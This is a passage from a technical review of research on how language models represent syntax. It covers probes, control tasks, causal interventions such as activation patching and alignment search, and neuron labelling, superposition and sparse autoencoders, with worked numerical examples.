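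The polar probe was much better than the structural probe at separating types of relation. The directions it found separated same-type from different-type links with a score of 95 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance. The structural probe scored 74 per cent, and a polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50. The raw activations, with no probe, scored 80. Diego-Simón and colleagues think the raw activations did this well because nouns, verbs and other parts of speech form clusters, which narrows down the possible relations. Part of speech can't distinguish a subject from an object, though, since both are usually nouns attached to a verb.

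The probe gets a link fully right when it finds the two words, the direction and the label. On text from the English Web Treebank, it scored 70.2 per cent by this measure on the larger BERT, 62.9 on Llama 2 7B and 60.6 on Mistral 7B. It thus did worse on the GPT-style models than on a much smaller BERT, in which each vector can draw on words to both sides.

Average scores hide some basic errors. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of probe on 80,000 constructed sentences. When adverbs separated subject and verb by three words, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points. "Dog" and "chased" are equally far apart in the running example. In sentences with a single prepositional phrase, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the polar probe tended to link the verb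 to "cabinet" as well as to "keys", and most of its parses were wrong. The problem was less severe with BERT.

The probe may be at fault. Most links in its training text join adjacent words, so B may learn to favour neighbours, and a linear map will distort any structure the model stores non-linearly. The model's own representation may also be wrong. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post by Hewitt, shows examples in which the larger BERT kept subject and verb close even as more nouns came between them, although the trees contained other errors. The post also warns that a probe can show only whether a model encodes a phenomenon in a form the probe can extract, not whether the model has learned it.

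### Control tasks

A probe trained on thousands of parsed sentences may itself learn some of the grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with tasks that have no linguistic content. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word the same random tag everywhere it occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. For dependency links, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe can master these control tasks only by memorising each word's assignment.

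Their results are for ELMo. The linear and bilinear probes are the simpler ones, and the others have one hidden layer of 1,000 units.

| Task and probe | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links, hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

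On parts of speech, the two probes are equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise random tags almost as well as it learns real ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The table's syntax results are less reassuring, since even the bilinear probe reached 82.4 per cent on arbitrary attachments. Dropout, which restrains a network by randomly switching off some of its inputs, raised this probe's selectivity to 16.7 but did little to raise that of the others.

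Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. A linear probe identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 per cent against 96.6), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe because many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

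Researchers still use control tasks, which train probes to predict random tags, as in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). The method assumes that accuracy on the control task depends only on the probe, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it also depends on the model. Probes were substantially less accurate on random tags when the model had random weights than when it was trained. A low selectivity score can therefore mean that the vectors make words easy to tell apart, rather than that the probe is too powerful. Control tasks also cannot detect whether a probe uses the meanings of words to guess how they connect.

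### Nonsense sentences

In "The dog chased cats", the meanings of the words suggest that "dog" and "chased" belong together. A probe trained on ordinary text could score well by learning such associations, without a representation of syntax. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) removed these associations by replacing many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in the test sentences of the English Web Treebank. The replacements were invented words with suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", so each sentence kept its parse. They then applied probes trained on normal text to the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2.

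Every score fell. Maudslay and Cotterell trained one probe to recover the tree rather than every distance, and the share of links it recovered dropped by 15.4 percentage points on average. All three models still beat the baselines on this measure, BERT by 20.4 points. The structural probe's score was the correlation between true and predicted distances. The best simple baseline for that score ignored the words and returned the most common tree shape for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over it shrank by 53 per cent, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77 per cent, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 of a baseline that linked each word to the next.

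Those baselines do well partly because an undirected tree without labels leaves out much of syntax. Five words allow only 125 such trees, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation labels of Universal Dependencies raises the number to just over a billion.

The drops show that the probes relied partly on meaning. The models may still represent syntax, and Maudslay and Cotterell explicitly decline to conclude otherwise. Training on normal text does not penalize a probe for using meaning when meaning helps. They argue that a fair test would also train the probe on nonsense, but this would require more invented words than they had. Part of the drop may also come from unfamiliar spelling, since the invented words did not appear in the models' training data.

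In *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) replaced content words with real words that occur elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech and the same kinds of grammatical links. This produced nonsensical but mostly grammatical sentences in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian. A probe that recovers directed, labelled trees kept most, though not all, of its performance on these sentences, which they take as evidence that the probe learns syntax independently of meaning. The drop was larger for GPT-style models than for BERT-style ones, and larger for finding the links than for labelling them.

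Some of that loss may come from ungrammatical test sentences. Human judges accepted 78 per cent of a sample of the English nonsense sentences as grammatical and 73 per cent of the German ones, compared with 36 and 10 per cent for an earlier method of generating nonsense. The improbability of the sentences is unlikely to explain much of the loss, because Diego-Simón and colleagues found that in ordinary text a word's predictability had almost no effect on whether the probes found its links.

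### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If a probe measures how well a model represents syntax, models from which it recovers better trees should make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are GPT-style models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia; seven are BERT-style; and four are T5 models, which have both an encoder and a decoder.

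Agarwal and colleagues trained three probes on each model. The first was the structural probe. The second, the orthogonal structural probe, only rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, predicts each word's governing word, so its links have a direction. They trained the probes on Penn Treebank text with parses from an automatic parser. To reduce the influence of word meaning, they subtracted each word's original embedding from its later vectors.

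For the behavioural test they used BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, and grouped the sets into 13 phenomena. One pair, for example, is "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Agarwal and colleagues ran each probe on the grammatical sentences, scored its trees, and fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

| Probe | β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
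|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model whose trees are 10 percentage points better would score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. None of the slopes is statistically significant, and the structural probe explains only about 5 per cent of the variation between models.

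Among individual phenomena, the only significant results after correction for multiple tests were for agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent, as in the "themselves" example. There the structural probe explained 27 per cent of the variation and the orthogonal probe 36 per cent. The structural probe had no significant relation to subject–verb agreement, where the slope was slightly negative, or to sentences with displaced objects, such as "What did the dog chase?".

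Agarwal and colleagues doubt even these results because of a fourth probe, which served as a control. A model with richer vectors might do better on any probe and also on BLiMP, which would produce a correlation unrelated to syntax. They therefore trained a probe to predict the similarity between two words of the same part of speech, as measured by word vectors that ignore context. This probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, even though its task involves no syntax. An isolated correlation is weak evidence when there are so many combinations of probe and phenomenon.

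A minimal pair may depend on only one link, so the score for a whole tree could still be too coarse. Agarwal and colleagues checked this on four of the hardest sets, two for agreement and two for displaced phrases. For each sentence, they recorded whether the structural probe had found the crucial link, such as the one from subject to verb, and whether the model had preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models. Two unrelated tests that each succeeded half the time would match in about half of cases. Comparing tree scores within each model, they also found only 8 of the 67 sets in which at least five models had significantly better trees for the pairs they got right than for those they got wrong.

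Thirty-two models are enough to detect a strong relation between probe scores and BLiMP scores but not to rule out a modest one, and the comparison covers only English. Still, the result fits what Chen and colleagues found when they compared attention heads with BLiMP scores. A probe score is therefore a poor basis for ranking models by grammatical ability. Each model may still use its tree, perhaps in a form that a linear probe captures better in some models than in others, but a correlation across models cannot test that.

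### The published record

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) is a systematic review of 337 articles that tested transformers for syntactic knowledge, covering research up to July 2025. It found that 85 per cent of the 147 studies that used probes reported recovering syntactic information. Of the 140 studies that examined internal mechanisms, such as neurons, attention heads or changes during training, 79 per cent reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. The two groups overlap because many of the mechanistic studies also used probes. Most studies that located syntactic information by layer found it easiest to recover from the middle layers.

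On the behavioural benchmark BLiMP, the median score was above 85 per cent for every category of agreement but below 75 per cent for most phenomena that involve meaning as well as form, including quantifiers, the reference of pronouns, and words such as "ever" that normally need a negative context. The best model matched or exceeded human accuracy in 7 of the 11 categories. The review also draws on 1,557 results from outside the benchmarks, covering 113 languages. The advantage for formal syntax was less clear-cut in these results, and accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points with each step up a scale of how well digital resources support a language.

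Probing success, by contrast, hardly varied between phenomena. If probes measured how well a model handles a construction, they should be less successful on the constructions that models get wrong. Graichen and colleagues see this mismatch as further support for Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion.

They also warn that publication bias may inflate the success rates, since positive findings are more likely to be published. Only extreme bias could hide a majority of unsuccessful studies. If half the unsuccessful probing studies had gone unpublished, the true success rate would be about 74 per cent instead of 85. For the true rate to be 50 per cent, more than four in five unsuccessful studies would have to be missing. The review included preprints, which should limit the problem, but left out theses, which may contain some null results.

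Lenient criteria for success distort the record more than missing studies do. The review relied on what each article reported, and a probe that beats a simple baseline can count as a success even if it depends partly on word meanings or neighbouring words. BERT alone accounts for 30 per cent of the results, and BERT and its variants for 58 per cent, so many of the successful probes are not independent confirmations that transformers learn syntax. The range of languages is also narrow, with 69 per cent of the articles testing only English. Only 19 per cent of the studies used interventions, so most of the evidence doesn't test whether a network uses the information found in it.

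## Interventions that test which syntax a model uses

To test whether a model uses the grammatical information that probes find in it, early experiments erased a property from the model's internal representations and measured how much its predictions worsened. Newer experiments copy the representation of a property from one sentence into another and check whether the model's next-word predictions change to match. Because the copied property can come from a different construction or language, these experiments also test how general the model's grammatical mechanisms are.

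### Erasing a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased grammatical information from the vectors that the smaller BERT uses to predict words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this with a new probe on what remained until the probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any directions were removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting words was about 94 per cent.

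| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Word accuracy after erasure (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions. A probe can also find the starts of phrases, but erasing this information did not harm the predictions, possibly because BERT uses it only in earlier layers. The result for dependency labels is much weaker evidence than it appears, because erasing them removed 738 directions from vectors of only 768 numbers, which leaves little information of any kind. When the words to be predicted were hidden, as they are in BERT's training, erasing dependency labels and erasing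 random directions both left an accuracy of 4.67 per cent.

Erasure also predicts only that the model will do worse. Swapping a property makes a more specific prediction.

### Swapping a property

A model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and "is" to "are" after "The key to the cabinet". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" both times. The hypothesis is that the model stores whether the subject is singular or plural and uses that to choose the verb.

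Activation patching can test this. A researcher takes an activation from the plural sentence (the source), such as the residual stream at "cabinet" in one layer, and copies it to the same place in the singular sentence (the base). "Cabinet" is the same word in both sentences, so any difference between the two vectors must come from earlier words.

Copying the whole vector transfers everything that differs between the runs. To transfer only the subject's number, the researcher needs a direction **a**, of length 1, that encodes it:

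h_new = h_base + (a · h_source − a · h_base) a

Suppose the base vector is (1, 2), the source vector is (6, 2) and **a** is (0.6, 0.8). The base's value along **a** is 2.2 and the source's is 5.2, so the swap adds 3 times **a** to the base, giving (2.8, 4.4). The new vector has the source's value along **a** and the base's value in the perpendicular direction.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should now prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinet". Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, a set of 29 linguistic tasks for testing such interventions, measure the change with a log odds-ratio:

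score = log( [p(is) / p(are)] before × [p(are) / p(is)] after )

If "is" has a probability of 0.40 and "are" 0.05 before the swap, and "is" has 0.10 and "are" 0.30 after it, the score is log(8 × 3), or about 3.2. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, but a positive score doesn't always mean that the preference flipped. If the swap had left "is" at 0.20 and "are" at 0.10, the score would still be about 1.4, even though "is" would still be more likely. A different measure, interchange intervention accuracy, compares the network's output after a swap with the output of the hypothesised algorithm after the same change. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a score of 1 means the two agree on every swap.

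### Learning which direction to swap

A probe's weights can serve as the direction, and so can the difference between the average plural and average singular activations. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), instead learns the direction from the effect of the swap. It starts with a random direction, performs the swap on many pairs of sentences, and adjusts the direction to minimise

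L = − Σ log p(source's next word | base sentence, swapped activation)

The model's weights stay fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed coordinate system, where a property can lie along one axis even if it is spread over many neurons. Some properties need several axes, and researchers originally had to find the number by trial and error. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaced this search with a mask learned along with the axes. Studies of syntax mostly swap activations along a single axis, because the properties they test have only two values.

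For subject-verb agreement across a phrase, as in "The author near the senators is", intervening on a single direction can have as much effect as intervening on the whole activation. Arora and colleagues tested this on a Pythia model with 31 million parameters, averaging the score at the best position in each layer over all layers. The learned direction scored 3.62, compared with 3.31 for the whole activation, 3.28 for a probe's direction and 0.02 for a random direction.

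Alignment search is effective because it is trained, but training also makes its scores hard to trust, since it might find a direction that forces the desired word whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, keeping the same sentences but training the swap to produce "dog" or "give" in place of the grammatical words. Selectivity is again the score on the real task minus the score on the control. The table shows averages over all the tasks.

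| Pythia model | Alignment search: score | Alignment search: selectivity | Probe: score | Probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.84 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 410 million | 10.24 | 3.96 | 3.69 | 4.20 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 2.48 | 3.42 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, about three quarters of alignment search's score disappears, and the probe's direction is the more selective. (A probe's selectivity can exceed its score because scores on the control can be negative.)

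The problem is especially clear in one task, where the smallest model had to choose "ever" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has", and "never" when the sentence began with "The" instead. The model did worse than chance, and copying the whole activation scored only 0.10, yet alignment search scored 5.50. A direction with so much more effect than the full vector is doing more than passing on information the model would normally use. Alignment search also found effects in an untrained model. A related, broader objection is that a flexible enough alignment can make a network appear to implement almost any algorithm.

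Even a direction that passes such controls may encode something less abstract than its label. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a perfect alignment for whether one word entails another, but this representation could be broken down into representations of the particular words, unlike a representation of whether two items were equal. Testing a direction on words and constructions absent from its training is therefore at least as important as its score.

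### Questions, relative clauses and other gaps

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked" but comes before "the man". Linguists call a displaced word or phrase such as "who" a filler, and the empty place after "liked" a gap. (This sense of "filler" differs from the one that means an item occupying a role.) "I know that the man liked him" has no gap. A model that tracks the dependency between filler and gap should predict a full stop after "liked" in the first sentence and an object in the second.

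Many English constructions have such gaps, and many linguistic theories hold that these constructions share an underlying mechanism. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models process them with a shared mechanism. The table gives an example of each construction, the sentence opening without a gap, and how many times the construction occurs in a corpus of 16,622 sentences.

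| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked | The boy and the man liked | 504 |
| Embedded question | I know who the man liked | I know that the man liked | 308 |
| Direct question | Who did the man like | Did the man like | 82 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked | It was clear that the man liked | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked | That the man liked | 6 |
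| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked | Actually, the man liked | 6 |

They counted embedded questions after "know" and after "wonder" as separate constructions, for a total of seven. They learned directions from six of these and tested them on the seventh. One control was subject–verb agreement, which has no gap. The other compared verbs that take an object, such as "liked", with verbs that don't, such as "ran". These sentences should continue with the same words as many of the filler-gap pairs, so this control would reveal a direction that only made full stops more likely.

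In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, directions transferred significantly better to the held-out construction than to either control at every position from the filler to the verb. At the verb, the average score was about 9, and including the tested construction in training changed the score by only about 0.5, which was not statistically significant. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results. This is good evidence that the constructions share something in the residual stream, and that what they share isn't a general direction for grammar, since the same swaps had little effect on agreement.

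The filler's animacy mattered much more than the construction. The score at the verb was about 4.3 points higher when the fillers in the training and test sentences were both animate, such as "who", or both inanimate, such as "what", than when they differed. Linguists' usual accounts of these constructions give animacy no such role. But changing "who" to "what" also changed other words in the test sentences, with "liked" becoming "built" and "him" becoming "it", so some of the effect may come from a direction that favours particular words.

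Transfer across clauses was weaker. Boguraev and colleagues applied directions from one-clause sentences to longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". The directions worked up to "nurse", where nothing yet indicates a second clause. They lost much of their effect at "said" and recovered by "liked".

### Frequency and the direction of transfer

If a model first develops a mechanism for common constructions and then reuses it for rare ones, transfer should run mostly from common to rare constructions. Boguraev and colleagues learned a direction from each construction alone and found some support for this. Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and there was a weak tendency for common ones to provide more.

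Two constructions did not fit the pattern. Relative clauses were the most common but provided little transfer, and topicalisation was among the rarest but received little. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grammatical similarity, since relative clauses do not closely resemble the rare constructions, nor topicalisation the common ones. Their regression links shared grammatical properties with greater transfer, but the small number of constructions makes it hard to separate the effects of similarity and frequency.

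In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) tested the frequency hypothesis on a small GPT-2 trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child encounters by age 12. They compared direct questions, which are common, with topicalisation, which is almost absent from speech to children.

| Direction learned from | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalisation |
|---|---|---|
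| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalisation | 7.82 | 9.79 |

Each direction worked best on its own construction, but both transferred to the other. Contrary to the hypothesis, the rare construction transferred better to the common one than the reverse, though this difference disappeared with further training. Matching animacy again helped, by 0.67 points on average. One construction ends with a question mark and the other with a full stop. Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation may affect their results, and it could explain some of the gap between the scores within and across constructions.

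Their results from earlier in training suggest that a model needs a lot of data to learn a general mechanism. Scores were around 3 after 10 million words, roughly what a child hears between the ages of two and five, and rose above 8 only after about 50 million. Children show sensitivity to gaps as early as 18 months.

### Shared heads and separate mechanisms

Different components could still produce a shared direction in the residual stream in each construction. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka looked for the components responsible by copying the whole output of one attention head or MLP at a time. This needs no training, so no learned direction could overfit. They used the same seven filler-gap constructions, but with a much larger vocabulary and several possible next words. Their control required the model to match a capital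 city with its country.

In a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, the same three heads contributed most to the prediction in all the filler-gap constructions. MLPs process the filler in early layers, the heads carry the information to the verb in middle layers, and later MLPs use it to produce the next word. The same heads stood out in 20 natural sentences, and Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion parameters also had shared mechanisms. These results support Boguraev and colleagues' main conclusion without relying on alignment search. Kumon and Yanaka also tried alignment search. The directions it found did not generalise to sentences with new vocabulary, but the pattern from copying whole outputs stayed the same.

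They also found that a construction's frequency affects how quickly it comes to use the shared mechanism. Residual stream scores for embedded questions were close to their final level after 4,000 training steps, while scores for the much rarer pseudo-clefts were still below their final level after 10,000.

Negative polarity items such as "any" and "ever" normally need a suitable context, such as the negation in "No student has liked any". Kumon and Yanaka tested eight such contexts, including conditionals, questions and superlatives, and found no mechanism common to all of them. For instance, attention carried the relevant information to the end of the sentence in earlier layers with "no" than in some other contexts. They suggest this is because the contexts differ in meaning as well as syntax.

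The three filler-gap heads may also do more than link fillers to gaps. Strengthening them improved the model's accuracy on several other parts of BLiMP. For subject–verb agreement, all of the improvement came from sentences in which a distracting phrase or clause separated the subject from the verb. This suggests that the heads help connect distant words in general, while the residual stream keeps information about number and gaps separate.

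### When particular words block the mechanism

Some sentences with a filler sound wrong even though their meaning is clear. "I know what she looked down and saw" is acceptable to most people, but "I know what she hates art and loves" isn't. Linguists use the term "island" for a construction that blocks the dependency between a filler, such as "what", and its gap. Both sentences have the same structure, two verb phrases joined by "and", so the difference in acceptability has to come from the words.

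In *Causal Drawbridges*, Boguraev and Mahowald (2026) first compared 25 language models with human ratings of such sentences. The models' expectation of a gap correlated with the ratings, with correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. For three small models (GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B), they then learned directions from ordinary embedded questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to 33 joined verb phrases. To guard against overfitting, they subtracted the scores of directions trained with the two expected next words swapped.

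The more strongly a model predicted a gap in a sentence, the better the ordinary direction worked. So the acceptable sentences appear to use the usual filler-gap mechanism, while the words in unacceptable ones block it to varying degrees. For gaps, at least, the models seem to use one mechanism across constructions, and its strength depends on the surrounding words. This fits the animacy results better than either a fully abstract rule or a separate mechanism for each construction.

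To find out what causes the blocking, Boguraev and Mahowald learned directions that make an unacceptable sentence behave like an acceptable one. They then took one of these directions, from GPT-2's activations at "and", and placed 100,000 snippets from old books along it. Snippets such as "crept up and stolen" lay near the acceptable end, and "meat and bread" near the other. They propose that the model represents "and" differently when it links stages of one event than when it lists things. But simple word vectors for the first verb phrase were enough to classify all 16 phrases in this experiment correctly. The direction could therefore reflect the kind of verb before "and", which Boguraev and Mahowald accept they can't rule out.

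### The same mechanism across languages

If a model has an abstract representation of number, a direction learned from the English "The men near the cabinet are" should also change the verb in Italian, from *è* to *sono* after *L'uomo vicino alla tavola*. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, using 15 languages in total. They studied number agreement across an intervening noun, the choice between "he" and "she", and gaps in embedded questions. Not every language has all three, since Chinese verbs, for example, do not mark number.

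In all four models and at every position tested, directions transferred between languages significantly better than to arbitrary next words or to the other two phenomena. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax. Each standard deviation of grammatical distance between two languages lowered the score by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on the phenomenon and the position. Similar languages also share more tokens and related words, so syntax may not be the only cause, but directions also transferred between languages written in different scripts.

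The evidence of abstraction is fairly strong for number. When the choice changed from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have", directions still transferred across languages significantly better than they did to arbitrary words. A direction that only raised the probability of "are" and its translations would not do this. The same test gave weaker results for gaps. Directions usually transferred better to new next words than to arbitrary ones, but the difference was not significant at most positions, perhaps partly because only seven languages were available.

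The amount of training text in a language had less effect on transfer than the English results might suggest. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data, it had little to do with how much a language took part in transfer for number and gaps. For pronoun gender, the correlation was 0.72, although each figure comes from only 7 to 13 languages. Languages that provided a lot of transfer in mGPT also tended to receive a lot, and most of them were grammatically close to many of the others.

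Successful transfer also leaves much of each language's mechanism unexplained. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues give the example of Arabic, which has singular, dual (for two of something) and plural forms. An English number direction might work less well in Arabic, but the swap would not show how the model represents the dual.

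## Neurons and features that respond to concepts

In the experiments on agreement and gaps, researchers looked inside the model for properties that linguists had already named. Researchers can also start with the model's parts and test what each one responds to. This could reveal properties nobody thought to look for, but it requires a reliable way to decide what a neuron represents, and the usual method has serious weaknesses.

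### Labelling a neuron

Researchers were finding neurons that respond to concepts before transformers existed. According to Barez and colleagues, in 1986 Hinton found neurons that encoded recognisable features. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets, line length and negation. The best-known early case is the "sentiment neuron", which Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever described in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a recurrent network only to predict the text of product reviews, but one of its units tracked whether a review was positive or negative.

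Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in 2023 and labelled every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they collected the passages that activated it most, and GPT-4 wrote a description of what the passages had in common. A second use of the language model, the simulator, then received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score for the label is the correlation between the true activations aₜ and the predicted ones pₜ:

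score = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √( Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² · Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² )

where ā and p̄ are the averages. Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words of "The dogs chased two cats" are 0, 8, 0, 2 and 6. From the label "plural nouns", the simulator might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 10, which gives a score of 0.95. But the label "animals" would lead to the same predictions and the same score. It takes a sentence like "The dog chased two cars" to tell the two labels apart.

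Most labels scored badly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels that scored 0.8 or higher. The labels also tended to be too broad. Even a high score is hard to interpret, because it may reflect the simulator's skill at guessing patterns as well as the quality of the label.

### Where labels fail

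Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Dreyer and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in an image classifier that responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars. A single label for such a neuron will either leave something out or be too vague to predict what the neuron responds to.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several descriptions instead of a single label. Its language-model agents split a broad description into separate conditions, group the similar ones, and rewrite each group's description several times to improve its score. They found an average of 2.2 to 2.5 concepts per neuron in the layers studied in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in those studied in Llama 3.1 8B. These counts depend on how finely the system divides the conditions. Even after the rewriting, the average scores were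 only 0.55 to 0.66 in Gemma, 0.56 to 0.59 in Qwen and 0.39 to 0.52 in Llama.

A label can also fit the passages it was based on but fail to describe how the neuron responds to other text. The strongest activations are a small and unusual sample of a neuron's behavior, and the choice of texts also affects which concept it appears to encode. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) found that a neuron could seem to encode one simple concept in one collection of text and a different one in another, because any ordinary collection covers only a narrow range of possible sentences.

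Huang and colleagues tested the labels from Bills's team more strictly in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They checked whether each neuron was active on all the texts that fitted its label and on no others, and whether changing its activation changed how the model handled the concept. Even the labels given with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing the activations had little or no effect of the kind the labels implied.

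### Superposition

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues developed it in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Suppose, for example, that two neurons represent three features, each with its own direction: (1, 0) for a plural noun, (0, 1) for a place name and (0.6, 0.8) for negation. The first neuron is active for plural nouns and negation, and the second for place names and negation, so neither neuron corresponds to a single concept.

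A later layer can still read the features by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction.

| What is present | Activations | Plural noun | Place name | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Place name | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Negation | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Plural noun and place name | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

If the later layer subtracts 0.8 from every reading and sets negative results to zero, each of the first three rows keeps only the correct feature, at 0.2. The last row shows what might happen at "Alps", a plural place name. The same operation leaves 0.2 for each of the two correct features, but 0.6 for negation, which is absent. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active at once. Larger layers have far more room for nearly perpendicular directions, so their features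 interfere less.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features are sparse directions, an algorithm might recover them from the activations alone. A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The vector z has many more entries than h, often dozens of times as many. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and zᵢ is that feature's activation. The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction of h, and the second penalises total activation, which favours using few features. A common variant, TopK, drops the activation penalty and instead sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero.

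An autoencoder can reconstruct a vector perfectly and still identify the wrong features, because its penalty favours the lowest total activation. Suppose it has learned the three directions in the example. It could rebuild (0.6, 0.8) from 0.6 of plural noun and 0.8 of place name, for a total activation of 1.4, or from negation alone, for a total of 1. The penalty favours negation, which is the correct feature here. For "Alps", at (1, 1), the correct features are plural noun and place name, with a total of 2, but the penalty favours 1.25 of negation and 0.25 of plural noun, which rebuild the same vector with a total of 1.5.

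Researchers usually label features, like neurons, by the texts that activate them most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and found features for the Golden Gate Bridge and brain science, among many others. Some features are closer to grammar. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that promotes "your" and its counterparts in Lithuanian, Thai and Korean. A list of such features would not show who did what to whom, since "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" could produce the same list.

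### Features for grammatical number

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, used autoencoders to trace grammatical number through the whole of a small Pythia model with six layers and 70 million parameters. They trained the autoencoders without grammatical labels on the outputs of every attention layer and MLP, on the token embeddings, and on the matrix that scores the next token. They define a feature's meaning by its causes and effects, so that meaning depends on the rest of the network, much as holists about meaning would expect.

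Their test sentences came in pairs that differed only in the number of the subject. In some, a phrase separated subject and verb, as in "The man in the park". In others a relative clause did, as in "The man that the dog sees". A third kind, such as "The man that the dog", stopped where the next verb should agree with the nearer noun. They kept features whose activations barely overlapped between singular and plural, as measured by Cliff's delta:

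δ = P(x > y) − P(x < y)

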